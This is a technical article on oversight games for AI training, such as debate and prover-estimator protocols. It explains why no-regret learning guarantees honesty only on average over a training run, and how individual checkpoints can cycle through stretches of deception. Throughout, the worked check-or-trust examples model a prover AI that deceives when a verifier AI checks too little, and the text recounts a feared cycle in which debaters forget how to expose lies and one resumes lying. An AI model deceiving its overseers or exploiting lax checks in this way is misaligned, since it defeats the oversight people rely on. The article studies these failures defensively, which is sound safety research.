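# Average and last-iterate guarantees in oversight games, and which checkpoint is deployed

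## Why does no-regret learning guarantee only the average over training?

An oversight game is a training game in which AI models argue, prove or check answers, and a judge's verdict sets their rewards. In debate, two models argue in front of the judge about which answer is right. In prover-verifier training, a prover argues for an answer and a verifier decides whether to accept it. Developers hope to use such games on questions whose answers people cannot easily check, by choosing rewards that make honesty the best strategy.

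A checkpoint is a model, or the strategy it plays, as saved at one moment of training. Theory papers call it an iterate. A developer usually deploys a single checkpoint, but the standard theory of learning in games guarantees good play only on average over the whole run. A guarantee about the final checkpoint alone is called a last-iterate guarantee.

The average guarantee comes from a theorem about zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a prover and a verifier play such a game for T rounds, adjusting their strategies as they go. A player's regret is the extra payoff it would have collected by playing its best fixed strategy in every round. A player is a no-regret learner if its regret per round shrinks to zero as T grows. When both players are no-regret learners, the pair of their time-averaged strategies approaches an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from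 which neither player could gain by changing its own strategy alone.

Freund and Schapire used this averaging argument to give a new proof of von Neumann's minmax theorem in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996), and returned to it in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). Cai, Luo and colleagues state the result as an exact equality in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025), and prove it for both two players and networks of many players.

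### The proof

Write u(x, y) for the prover's expected payoff when the prover plays the mixed strategy x (a set of probabilities over its actions) and the verifier plays y. The verifier's payoff is −u(x, y). Let xₜ and yₜ be the strategies in round t, and x̄ and ȳ their averages over all T rounds. The duality gap of a pair of strategies is the total that the two players could gain by switching to best responses. For the averaged pair it is

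gap(x̄, ȳ) = maxₓ u(x, ȳ) − min_y u(x̄, y).

Expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. A strategy x therefore earns against the averaged verifier exactly the average of what it would have earned against y₁, …, y_T, and the same holds with the roles reversed:

u(x, ȳ) = (1/T) Σ u(x, yₜ)  and  u(x̄, y) = (1/T) Σ u(xₜ, y).

Put these into the gap, multiply by T, then subtract and add the payoff that the prover really earned, Σ u(xₜ, yₜ):

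T · gap(x̄, ȳ) = [maxₓ Σ u(x, yₜ) − Σ u(xₜ, yₜ)] + [Σ u(xₜ, yₜ) − min_y Σ u(xₜ, y)].

The first bracket is the prover's regret and the second is the verifier's. Dividing by T gives the theorem that the duality gap of the averages equals the sum of the regrets divided by T.

Linearity lets us replace T different opponents with one averaged opponent in the second displayed line. After that, only sums over the whole run appear. Reordering the rounds, while keeping each prover strategy paired with the verifier strategy it met, would change neither player's regret nor the gap of the averages. The theorem therefore holds equally for a run that ends near equilibrium and for the same run rearranged to end far from it.

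The proof also needs the game to be zero-sum, because otherwise the sums of earned payoffs in the two brackets would not cancel. In other games, low regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker result. This is a joint pattern of play from which no player would gain by committing beforehand to one fixed action. Such play can still be bad. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) cites an example in which the players use only strictly dominated strategies, meaning strategies that some alternative beats whatever the opponent does.

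Low regret is easy to achieve when there are few actions. The algorithm that Freund and Schapire analysed, a form of multiplicative weights, keeps one weight per action and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it multiplies each weight by a factor that is smaller for actions that would have lost more. With n actions and losses between 0 and 1, the learner's average loss over T rounds exceeds that of the best fixed strategy by at most √(2 ln n / T) + ln n / T. For two actions and ten thousand rounds, this is about 0.012. The bound holds for any opponent, even one who chooses each move after seeing the learner's current probabilities.

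### A cycle with zero regret

A small game, with payoffs invented for illustration, shows how much the theorem leaves unconstrained. A prover answers honestly or deceives, and a verifier checks the answer or trusts it. Each entry is the prover's payoff, and the verifier receives its negative.

| | Verifier checks | Verifier trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Prover is honest | 0.5 | 0 |
| Prover deceives | −1 | +1 |

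The verifier loses 0.5 when it checks an honest answer, because the effort is wasted. It gains 1 when it catches a deception and loses 1 when it misses one.

Let p be the share of answers on which the prover deceives and q the share that the verifier checks. The prover earns 0.5q from honesty and −q + (1 − q) = 1 − 2q from deception, which are equal at q = 0.4. If the verifier checks less than this, the prover does best to deceive every time, and if it checks more, the prover does best never to deceive. The prover earns 0.5(1 − p) − p = 0.5 − 1.5p when the verifier checks and p when it trusts, which are equal at p = 0.2. At equilibrium, the prover deceives on 20% of answers, the verifier checks 40% of all answers, and the prover earns 0.2 per round, which is the value of the game.

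Now suppose that a training run passes again and again through four checkpoints. The prover's payoff at each is 0.5q + p − 2.5pq.

| Checkpoint | Deception rate p | Checking rate q | Prover's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.425 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.075 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The average strategies are exactly the equilibrium. Against a verifier who checks 40% of answers on average, every fixed strategy would have earned the prover 0.2 per round, which is what it earned, so its regret is zero. The verifier's regret is also zero, because checking and trusting give the same loss of 0.2 against the prover's average deception rate of 20%. Yet the prover never deceives at the first two checkpoints and deceives on half of its answers at the third.

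Ordinary incentives drive the loop if we read the checkpoints as snapshots with many small updates in between. At checkpoint 1 the prover is honest, so every check is wasted and the verifier cuts its checking from 50% to 10%. Deception has a higher expected payoff than honesty once checking falls below 40%, but at checkpoint 2 the prover has not yet reacted. Its expected payoff there is 0.8 from deception and 0.05 from honesty, so its deception rate then climbs to 50%.

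By checkpoint 3, the verifier loses 0.5 per round by trusting and would gain 0.25 by checking, so its checking rate rises sharply to 90%. Once that rate passes 40%, deception earns the prover less than honesty, and by checkpoint 4 the prover deceives only 30% of the time. At that checkpoint, honesty earns the prover 0.45 and deception earns it −0.8. The prover then stops deceiving, and the verifier responds by checking less often. Its checking rate has fallen to 50% and is still falling when the run returns to checkpoint 1.

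Regret does not reflect this movement because it compares the learner with one fixed strategy. A prover that chose a new best response at each checkpoint would have earned 0.25, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.45, a mean of 0.575, compared with the 0.2 the prover actually got. The shortfall against this stronger benchmark is called dynamic regret. A learner with small dynamic regret would have to play nearly as well as possible in most rounds, but Cai and colleagues point out that no algorithm can keep dynamic regret growing more slowly than T against an opponent who sets the payoffs adversarially. Ordinary regret bounds hold against every opponent because they use a weaker benchmark.

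### Standard algorithms do cycle

A loop drawn by hand shows only that play can cycle with zero regret. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved that a large family of no-regret learners, called "follow the regularised leader", does cycle. In each round, these learners pick the mixed strategy that maximises total payoff against everything the opponent has done so far, minus a penalty for extreme strategies. The family includes multiplicative weights and a form of gradient ascent. The proof covers an idealised version in which the learners update continuously instead of in rounds.

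In that version, a player's average regret after time t is at most a constant divided by t, whatever the opponent does. But if the game has an equilibrium that puts positive probability on every action, almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The proof uses the fact that the learning process preserves volume in the space of accumulated payoff differences, so a region of starting points can never shrink to a single point. Another quantity stays constant along each run, which keeps the run bounded. The recurrence then follows from Poincaré's recurrence theorem. Mertikopoulos and colleagues conclude that fast regret minimisation does not imply convergence to equilibrium.

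For multiplicative weights in the check-or-trust game, with both players learning at the same speed, the constant quantity is

0.2 ln p + 0.8 ln(1 − p) + 0.4 ln q + 0.6 ln(1 − q).

The starting rates determine the whole orbit. If a run starts with a deception rate of 50% and a checking rate of 40%, deception will swing between 50% and about 3.6% for as long as training lasts, and checking will swing between roughly 15% and 70%. But the time-averages settle at 20% for deception and 40% for checking.

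Real training takes steps of finite size, which makes the problem worse. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that multiplicative weights moves away from any equilibrium that mixes over all actions and drifts towards the boundary, where some actions have probability near zero. They measured distance from equilibrium by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The result also covers players who use different step sizes and other members of the follow-the-regularised-leader family. It holds even when step sizes shrink over time, so lowering the learning rate in the usual way does not solve the problem.

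Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain the drift geometrically. In continuous time, gradient learning moves along a circle around the equilibrium. A step of finite size follows the tangent instead and lands slightly outside the circle. In the check-or-trust game, let a = p − 0.2 and b = q − 0.4 be the distances from equilibrium. If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same time, a becomes a − 2.5ηb and b becomes b + 2.5ηa, so the squared distance a² + b² grows by the factor 1 + 6.25η². With η = 0.04, the squared distance grows by 1% per step. After a hundred steps, the pair (p, q) is about 64% further from equilibrium, unless it has already hit the edge of the permitted range.

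*Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) analyzes these swings in two-player zero-sum games whose only equilibrium mixes over all actions, as in the check-or-trust game. For small enough fixed steps, at least two action probabilities rise above some fixed level and fall below any positive threshold infinitely often. The theorem does not identify these actions. Randomness in the updates does not restore convergence either. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that the stochastic version of the algorithm also tends to the boundary of the strategy space in every non-trivial two-player zero-sum game.

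The order of updates matters more. Textbooks usually have the players update simultaneously, but Bailey and colleagues observe that neural-network training commonly has them take turns, which avoids keeping a copy of the old parameters. They proved that gradient learners who take turns no longer spiral outwards, at least when strategies can be any real vectors and the steps are not too large. The bound on each player's total regret is then a constant, instead of growing with the number of steps T. The strategies still circle the equilibrium at a roughly constant distance, so longer training does not bring the final checkpoint closer to it.

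The overshoot happens because a multiplicative-weights prover acts on the running total of all past payoffs. When checking climbs back above 40%, deception becomes the worse choice, but the advantage it built up during the lax period is still in the total. The prover therefore keeps deceiving too often until enough bad rounds have cancelled that advantage. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, describe the same build-up of "memory" in more refined variants of multiplicative weights. Other algorithms avoid the problem by forgetting faster.

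All the cycling results depend on the equilibrium being mixed. Mertikopoulos and colleagues also studied games in which no equilibrium uses every action. In these games, continuous-time learners abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and keep cycling among the rest. If the game has a single equilibrium and each player uses just one action in it, play converges because each player has only that action left. Whether a game that trains for honesty can have such an equilibrium depends on how its designer sets the rewards.

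### Language models and the missing regret bound

The averaging theorem holds however the players learn, so if two neural networks play a zero-sum game, the duality gap of their averaged output distributions equals their summed regrets divided by T. But the theorems above do not prove that the regrets are small for policy gradients, the family of methods that adjust a network's weights to make well-rewarded outputs more likely.

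Standard regret bounds for gradient methods assume that the payoff is linear or concave in the quantity being updated. One obstacle to applying them to a network is that training updates its weights, and its expected payoff is linear in its output probabilities but not in its weights. When the assumption fails, a learner can get stuck where the gradient is close to zero, even though a distant strategy would have a much higher payoff.

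Even in the check-or-trust game, policy gradient can learn much more slowly than multiplicative weights. When the verifier checks 10% of the time, deception earns the prover 0.75 more than honesty. If the prover starts by deceiving on one answer in a thousand, multiplicative weights adds 0.75η to the log-odds of deceiving in every round and reaches a 50% deception rate after about 9/η rounds. If the prover instead follows the exact policy gradient, with the log-odds as its only trainable parameter, each step is multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of deceiving, because an action that the policy rarely takes contributes little to the gradient. Reaching 50% then takes about 1,350/η rounds, and the prover falls further behind the best fixed strategy throughout. The delay grows as the initial probability of deceiving shrinks, so the regret bound for multiplicative weights does not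 carry over directly to policy gradient.

The other obstacle is the number of actions. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) models a debate as a game whose actions are all possible responses of a given length n, which makes N = 2ⁿ actions, with n in the hundreds or thousands. For n = 1,000, multiplicative weights would have to update 2¹⁰⁰⁰ weights in every round. The number of rounds it needs is manageable because it grows only with ln N, and Freund and Schapire's bound falls to 0.1 after roughly 150,000 rounds for the same n.

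Even a strong model that can find the best response directly may need a very long time to reach an approximate equilibrium. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) considers players with a best-response oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that returns the best action against any mixture of opposing play in a single time step. It proves that when each player has N actions, finding an approximate equilibrium still takes time on the order of √N in the worst case, which is 2⁵⁰⁰ steps for N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A corollary covers continuous parameters. If the losses are assumed only to change at a bounded rate, driving average regret to zero takes time exponential in the number of dimensions, even with an oracle for the offline problem. These worst-case results do not show that any particular pair of trained debaters has high regret, but they rule out a proof of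 low regret that relies only on each model's skill at finding good responses.

In the check-or-trust game, always playing the best response to the verifier's past record does not guarantee the prover no regret, because it makes the prover predictable. A verifier who knows the rule can check in exactly the rounds when the prover deceives and trust in the others, so the prover earns −1 or 0 in each round. The best fixed strategy in hindsight earns at least the value of the game, 0.2 per round. The prover's average regret therefore never falls below 0.2.

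Random noise makes a player's choices less predictable, and the positive result of Chen and colleagues relies on this. Their "smooth" oracle adds a random amount to each action's total past reward before it picks the largest. Drawing on earlier work by Kalai and Vempala, they show that a player who calls this oracle once per round has expected regret of order √(T ln N). Since ln N is proportional to n, the bound grows with the square root of the response length, whereas a bound that grew with N itself would be too large to be useful. If both debaters achieve this regret, then by the averaging theorem the duality gap of their average play is of order √(n/T).

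Chen and colleagues add their own algorithm, which also controls internal regret, the most a player could have gained by replacing one particular action with another every time it played that action. With high probability, the algorithm keeps both internal and ordinary regret at order √(T ln N), even though the opponent adapts to the player's moves. Each round, it averages slightly more than T noisy oracle answers and then solves for a strategy consistent with the average. Controlling internal regret matters less in debate, because low ordinary regret is already sufficient for a zero-sum game.

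The result depends on an oracle that Chen and colleagues assume can find the exact maximum over 2ⁿ noisy totals in one unit of time. They do not prove that a language model does this. In their debate experiment, they imitated the oracle by adding noise to the judge's scores and sampling the debaters' answers at random. Even with such an oracle, the bound applies only to the average. The one-call-per-round method outputs a pure strategy in every round, meaning a single response with no mixing. A prover that learned the check-or-trust game this way would deceive on every answer or on none at each checkpoint, and the 20% deception rate would exist only as an average over the run.

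## What does an average honesty guarantee say about one checkpoint?

The averaging theorem bounds how far the averaged players are from equilibrium, but it does not establish that equilibrium play is honest. In the check-or-trust game, a run that converged perfectly would still produce a prover that deceives on 20% of its answers. An honesty guarantee therefore requires showing both that the trained players are near an equilibrium and that a prover near equilibrium answers correctly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier work on no-regret learning for debate, including work by Chen and colleagues, proves the first claim and assumes the second.

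*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the second claim for one protocol. The results below come from the July 2026 version, which corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

### The protocol

Debate protocols break a hard question into easier subclaims until a human can judge one of them directly. In older versions, a dishonest debater can split a false claim so that one of the pieces must be wrong but neither side can find out which. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares it to a code change that puts all its logic into one giant function, where a reviewer can be fairly sure that there are bugs without being able to point to one. In the paper's new protocol, the opponent only has to assign sensible probabilities to the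 subclaims and does not need to find the flaw.

A debate about a yes-or-no question runs as follows.

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or no at random with that probability and pays the prover a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover declares whether the estimator's latest probability was too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
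3. The estimator gives probabilities for the truth of the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the claim above them, the prover gains in proportion to the difference when it named the right direction, and loses when it named the wrong one.
4. The prover picks a subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat on it. After d splits, a human judges the last claim, and the prover gains or loses according to the estimator's error there.

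The estimator's payoff is the negative of the prover's, so the game is zero-sum. The stakes start at 1/ρ^(d+1) for the opening answer and grow by a factor of ρ at each stage, reaching 1 at the human's verdict.

ρ measures how sensitive an argument is to small errors. A split of a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most e, the answer they imply for the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρe. This corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability of error, whereas the faulty preprint used probabilities conditional on other subclaims. Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two thirds do. Overturning the claim takes errors in a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. Four subclaims that must all be true also give a ρ of 4. If only 50 of 99 studies supported the claim, a single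 error would overturn it and ρ would be 50.

Stability protects an honest prover. Suppose ρ = 4 and an estimator's probability for the main claim is off by 0.4. To stay consistent, the estimator must be off by at least 0.1 on some subclaim, where the stakes are four times as high. An honest prover who always pursues the subclaim with the worst estimate will eventually be rewarded for the error, at the latest when the human judges. Honest play therefore earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in expectation against every estimator, on any question where the splits are stable and the prover can answer every subclaim.

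Against a dishonest prover, the proof constructs an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot distinguish from the truth. The prover then cannot predict the direction of the estimator's errors, so the later rounds pay it almost nothing. It keeps only the opening reward, which it earns about as often as its answer is right. For every prover strategy, some estimator limits the prover's expected payoff to

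(probability that the prover is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where a larger estimator makes η smaller. This half of the result, soundness, does not require stability.

The construction uses gradient descent on the true answers, which nobody has in practice. It shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training still has to find it. The estimator in the proof can also consult the prover's strategy. In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving says the argument would not hold if the prover were stronger than the estimator or very different from it.

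### Honesty at equilibrium

The two bounds combine into a theorem about Stackelberg equilibria, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds as well as it can. The theorem requires that one prover strategy can answer the question and all its subclaims, and that the splits are stable. Each condition may fail on at most ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where ε is a small chosen number. In an approximate equilibrium with tolerance α, neither player could gain more than α by changing its strategy. If α is below ε/ρ^(d+1), the prover is correct with probability above 1 − 5ε in every such equilibrium.

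To see why, suppose the prover is wrong on a share γ of questions. Some estimator holds it to (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η, while honest play would secure about (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1). Near equilibrium, the second figure can exceed the first by at most 2α, one α for each player's slack. Rearranging gives

γ ≤ 2ε + ρ^(d+1)η + 2ρ^(d+1)α,

which is below 5ε when η equals ε/ρ^(d+1).

With ε = 0.01, ρ = 4 and d = 3, the prover is correct on more than 95% of questions, and ρ^(d+1) is 256. Stability and answerability may then each fail on at most one question in 25,600. The tolerance is so small because honesty accounts for little of the total reward. At equilibrium, a prover that is always right gets an average reward of about 0.004 per debate, and being wrong on another 5% of questions lowers that average by only 0.0002, whereas the reward from a single debate can be about +1 or −1.

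The theorem also assumes the human's verdicts are correct. Lechner and colleagues show how much wrong verdicts can matter in a different model, where the debaters have to learn what the judge accepts. For any constant m above 1, there are problems that the best deterministic learner learns after m mistakes when every verdict is correct. If k verdicts are wrong, every learner makes on the order of mk mistakes on the same problems.

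### From equilibrium to the averaged prover

Let δ be the duality gap of the averaged players, which equals their summed regrets divided by the number of rounds. By the definition of the gap, the averaged prover earns at least the value of the game minus δ against every estimator. Honest play guarantees about (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1), so the value is at least that much. If the soundness bound applies to the averaged prover, its error rate is at most 2ε + ρ^(d+1)(η + δ). When δ is below ε/ρ^(d+1), this bound is below 4ε, which is within the theorem's limit of 5ε.

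However, the published proof does not show that soundness applies to an averaged prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define each player's options as a finite set of functions, with no mixtures, and they construct the estimator against one fixed prover. The averaged prover is a mixture that plays a randomly drawn checkpoint. A good estimator exists for each checkpoint separately, but an estimator without information about which checkpoint it faces cannot select the right response. Giving it that information would mean bounding its dynamic regret, which ordinary no-regret learning does not do. A single language model that samples its answers raises the same difficulty, because it is also a mixture of fixed functions.

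The proof can probably be repaired by having each step of the gradient descent test the estimator against a weighted average of all the checkpoints that might have produced the debate so far. The estimator would then have to use many checkpoints instead of one, so the published limit on its size would no longer hold. The rest of this section assumes that some version of the theorem covers mixtures.

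### How many rounds the guarantee needs

In the example above, δ must be below 0.01/256, or about 0.000039. With the smooth oracle that Chen and colleagues assume, each player's regret is of order √(T ln N) after T rounds. For N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible responses, ln N is about 693. If the unstated constant is 1 and both players have this regret, the requirement is

2√(693/T) < 0.000039, or T > 1.8 × 10¹².

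The bound therefore guarantees 95% correctness only after roughly two trillion rounds. With the explicit constants for multiplicative weights and payoffs between −1 and 1, the figure rises to about 15 trillion. These are worst-case bounds, so a particular run could reach 95% correctness sooner.

The estimate also assumes that every round uses exact expected payoffs over the whole distribution of questions. Its most generous assumption is that N counts only the possible 1,000-bit responses to a single prompt. A strategy in prover-estimator debate is instead a function from questions and transcripts to messages. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the logarithm of the number of such strategies is as large as the number of weights in the debaters' networks. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, ln N is about 11 billion and the bound rises to 3 × 10¹⁹ rounds.

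The number of rounds grows with the square of ρ^(d+1), so at ρ = 4 each extra level of depth multiplies it by 16. With more robust arguments, at ρ = 2, the original number of rounds would fall to about seven billion. The estimator's size depends on the same square. With four subclaims per split and the unstated constant again set to 1, the theorem allows the estimator about 10¹⁴ gates for each bit of the question, and each gate may query the prover.

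Cai and colleagues describe a faster algorithm, optimistic multiplicative weights, which counts the most recent payoffs twice. When both players use it, the gap of their averages shrinks at a rate of order (ln N)/T, which would reduce training from two trillion rounds to about 18 million. But like ordinary multiplicative weights, it is impractical with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ actions.

Experiments have been much shorter. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning on Llama models of one to eight billion parameters, for around 100 iterations. The prover's average reward stayed negative or near zero, and the estimator's calibration did not steadily improve. They also trained the estimator to match an oracle's labels instead of giving it the negative of the prover's reward, so the players were not learning a zero-sum game. Their result is evidence that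 the protocol is hard to train, but it does not contradict the theorem, because the players never came near the equilibrium the theorem requires.

### What carries over to a single checkpoint

Suppose a run of 1,000 checkpoints meets the tolerance, and the averaged prover is wrong on 5% of questions. A developer deploys one of the checkpoints.

In prover-estimator debate, the prover answers before the estimator moves, so its error rate depends only on its own strategy and is linear in that strategy. The averaged prover draws a checkpoint uniformly at random and gives that checkpoint's answer, so its error rate is exactly the mean of the checkpoints' error rates. A checkpoint drawn this way therefore has an expected error rate of 5%.

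The duality gap, by contrast, is convex, so the gap of an average is at most the average of the gaps and can be much smaller. The four checkpoints of the check-or-trust loop show this difference.

| | Deception rate | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| Mean of the four | 0.2 | 0.625 |
| Averaged players | 0.2 | 0 |

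At checkpoint 3, for example, the prover could earn 0.8 by always deceiving, and the verifier could limit it to −0.25 by always checking, so the gap is 1.05. The averaged players have no gap because opposite weaknesses cancel. The verifier checks too little at checkpoints 2 and 3 and too much at checkpoints 1 and 4. No single fixed strategy exploits both weaknesses, but an opponent who knows which checkpoint it faces can exploit either one.

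The difference can persist through very long training. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) shows that for any number of rounds T, there is a game with two actions per player in which a checkpoint drawn uniformly at random from a run of optimistic multiplicative weights has an expected gap of at least order 1/log T. A long block of consecutive checkpoints all have large gaps, even though the gap of the averages shrinks like 1/T. If the constants were 1, a bound on the expected gap that holds for all such games could not fall below 0.000039 until T exceeded e^25,600.

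The honesty theorem can't be applied directly to a checkpoint drawn at random, because the theorem requires a tiny gap and the checkpoint's own gap may be thousands of times too large. The checkpoint's expected error rate is still 5%, but only because the theorem covers the average and error rates are linear.

The gap matters more if the opponent is also deployed. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) propose running the debate during deployment too, without human judges, and trusting the prover's answer unless the opponent finds a flaw. The corresponding failure in the check-or-trust loop is a deceptive answer that the verifier does not check. Such failures make up 45% of answers at checkpoint 3, 3% at checkpoint 4 and none at the other two. The mean is 12%, the same as for the averaged players, but about 94% of the failures come from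 checkpoint 3, where deception is frequent and the verifier is lax.

### How many checkpoints can be bad

Markov's inequality turns an average error rate into a limit on the share of bad checkpoints. If the mean error rate is 5%, the share of checkpoints with an error rate of at least a is at most 0.05/a. Among 1,000 checkpoints, 50 could be wrong on every question, or 100 on half the questions, or 500 on a tenth of them, if the remaining checkpoints made no errors. The mean error rate is exactly 5% in each case, so the average alone can't give a tighter limit.

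Making bad draws rare takes many more rounds. Suppose a developer wants at most one chance in 1,000 of drawing a checkpoint that is wrong half the time. The mean error rate must then be 0.05%, which requires an ε of 0.0001. The number of rounds grows with 1/ε², so the estimate of two trillion rises ten-thousandfold, to about 2 × 10¹⁶. Whether a few bad checkpoints are tolerable depends on the deployment. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, combines debate with continued training in low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage.

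The 5% is also an average over questions. If one kind of question makes up at most 5% of the training distribution, every checkpoint could get every such question wrong without violating the guarantee. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a later protocol that makes honesty the best policy on each individual question. This result concerns optimal play, so it does not remove the averaging over checkpoints.

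At least one checkpoint must have an error rate no higher than the average, but the guarantee does not identify which one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the prover's expected payoff to judge whether training has succeeded. For a single checkpoint, that payoff is informative only if the estimator responds almost optimally to that checkpoint. In the example with ρ^(d+1) = 256, a fixed prover that earns at least s against every estimator must be correct with probability at least 256s − 0.01. But its payoff against the estimator saved at the same moment can be high because that estimator is weak. In the check-or-trust loop, for example, the prover's highest payoff, 0.425, comes at checkpoint 3, where it deceives most often.

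A difference of five percentage points in correctness changes the expected payoff by only 0.0002, while the payoff of a single debate can be about 1 in either direction. Even with a strong estimator, detecting that difference could take tens of millions of debates for each checkpoint.

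## Is honest play an equilibrium at which training can settle?

If training settled at honest play, a developer could simply deploy the last checkpoint. This cannot happen in the check-or-trust game, because in its only equilibrium the prover deceives on 20% of its answers. A designer can choose other rewards, however, and play that starts near an equilibrium stays near it much more reliably for some equilibria than for others.

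### Strict equilibria

An equilibrium is strict if any player who changed strategy alone would do worse. A strict equilibrium is always pure, because a player who mixes two actions must be indifferent between them. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, proved that only strict equilibria are both stable and attracting under follow-the-regularised-leader learning, the family that includes multiplicative weights. An equilibrium is stable if runs that start close enough to it stay close, and attracting if runs that start close enough converge to it.

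The volume preservation that causes the cycles also prevents any fully mixed equilibrium from being both stable and attracting. Near a pure strategy, however, the chosen action's lead in accumulated payoff can grow without limit, so the strategy can converge while the accumulated payoffs keep changing. Earlier work had proved that strict equilibria are stable and attracting.

Flokas and colleagues assume continuous time and exact payoffs. Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, add random shocks to the payoffs and find that strict equilibria survive them. A run that starts near one converges to it with high probability, and under multiplicative weights the remaining distance shrinks roughly exponentially. If honest play were a strict equilibrium and training had come near it, the final checkpoint would deserve more trust than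 an average guarantee can justify. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) starts from the fact that some other learning rules can converge to mixed equilibria, and examines smoothed best responses in particular.

### Checking an honest prover earns nothing

Let c be the prover's payoff when the verifier checks an honest answer. In the original check-or-trust game, c is 0.5, the amount the verifier loses on a wasted check. An honest prover and a trusting verifier are never in equilibrium, because the prover would gain 1 by deceiving. Honest play can therefore be a strict equilibrium only if the verifier checks every answer. In that case, the prover loses by deceiving if c is above −1, but the verifier loses by trusting only if c is below 0, which means the verifier would have to gain something from checking honest answers.

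Blockchain researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. In the systems they design, verifiers earn money by checking computations that provers have done. *It Takes Two* (2024) states a theorem that no payment scheme has a pure equilibrium in which both sides are honest if verifiers report only success or failure, honest work always passes, and checking has a positive cost. A verifier facing an honest prover would save money by reporting success without checking. According to *opML* (2024), which concerns machine-learning computations on a blockchain, a rational verifier never checks when cheating is rarer than some threshold, and cheating then becomes profitable. In the check-or-trust game, that threshold is the 20% equilibrium cheating rate.

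### The cycle that debate's inventors feared

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate* and hoped that training would be stable around honest equilibria. They also described how it might fail. Both debaters learn to be honest, and along the way they learn to point out flaws. Once neither lies, they forget how to expose lies, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while.

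This can happen even when checking is free. Set c to 0, and let the verifier stand for the debater who would have to expose the lie:

| | Verifier checks | Verifier trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Prover is honest | 0 | 0 |
| Prover deceives | −1 | +1 |

If the prover deceives at rate p and the verifier checks at rate q, the prover earns p(1 − 2q). The prover can't gain by deceiving when q is at least 50%, so every profile with an honest prover and a checking rate of at least 50% is an equilibrium. None of these equilibria is strict, because the verifier earns 0 from either action against an honest prover.

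Without forgetting or noise, this game settles. Under multiplicative weights in continuous time, with both players learning at the same speed, (1 − p)√(q(1 − q)) stays constant, where p is the rate of deception and q the rate of checking. If a run starts with 50% deception and 10% checking, deception climbs to 70% and then falls towards zero, while checking rises to about 98%. A run that starts with 10% deception and 50% checking ends with about 72% checking. Both runs end in honest play, but at different equilibria. If something outside the game then moved checking from 72% to 60%, the payoffs would give no incentive to move it back.

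Forgetting is such an outside influence. A network's weights keep changing during training, and a skill that earns no reward can decay. (This forgetting differs from that of the "forgetful" algorithms of Cai and colleagues, which discount old payoffs.) Suppose the checking rate starts at 80% and shrinks by 1% of its current value in each honest round. After n rounds the rate is 0.8 × 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 50% at n = 47, and deception then has a higher expected payoff than honesty.

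The outcome depends on how fast the players react. Suppose the verifier does not respond to lies for five rounds, then relearns at once, returning to an 80% checking rate and staying there until the lies stop. The prover may respond either to the current checking rate or, under a rule called fictitious play, to the average rate over the whole run.

| | Responds to current rate | Responds to average rate |
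|---|---|---|
| Honest rounds before the first lie | 47 | 104 |
| Checking rate when lying starts | 50% | 28% |
| Deceptive rounds before honesty returns | 5 | 10 |

The prover with the longer memory stays honest for longer, but the verifier is laxer by the time it starts lying, and its first lies go unchecked 72% of the time. It also keeps lying for five rounds after checking has recovered, until the average catches up. The other prover gains at most 0.04 per answer from lying, but about half of its lies go unchecked, so this small gain is a poor measure of the harm. Both provers alternate between long honest stretches and short deceptive ones.

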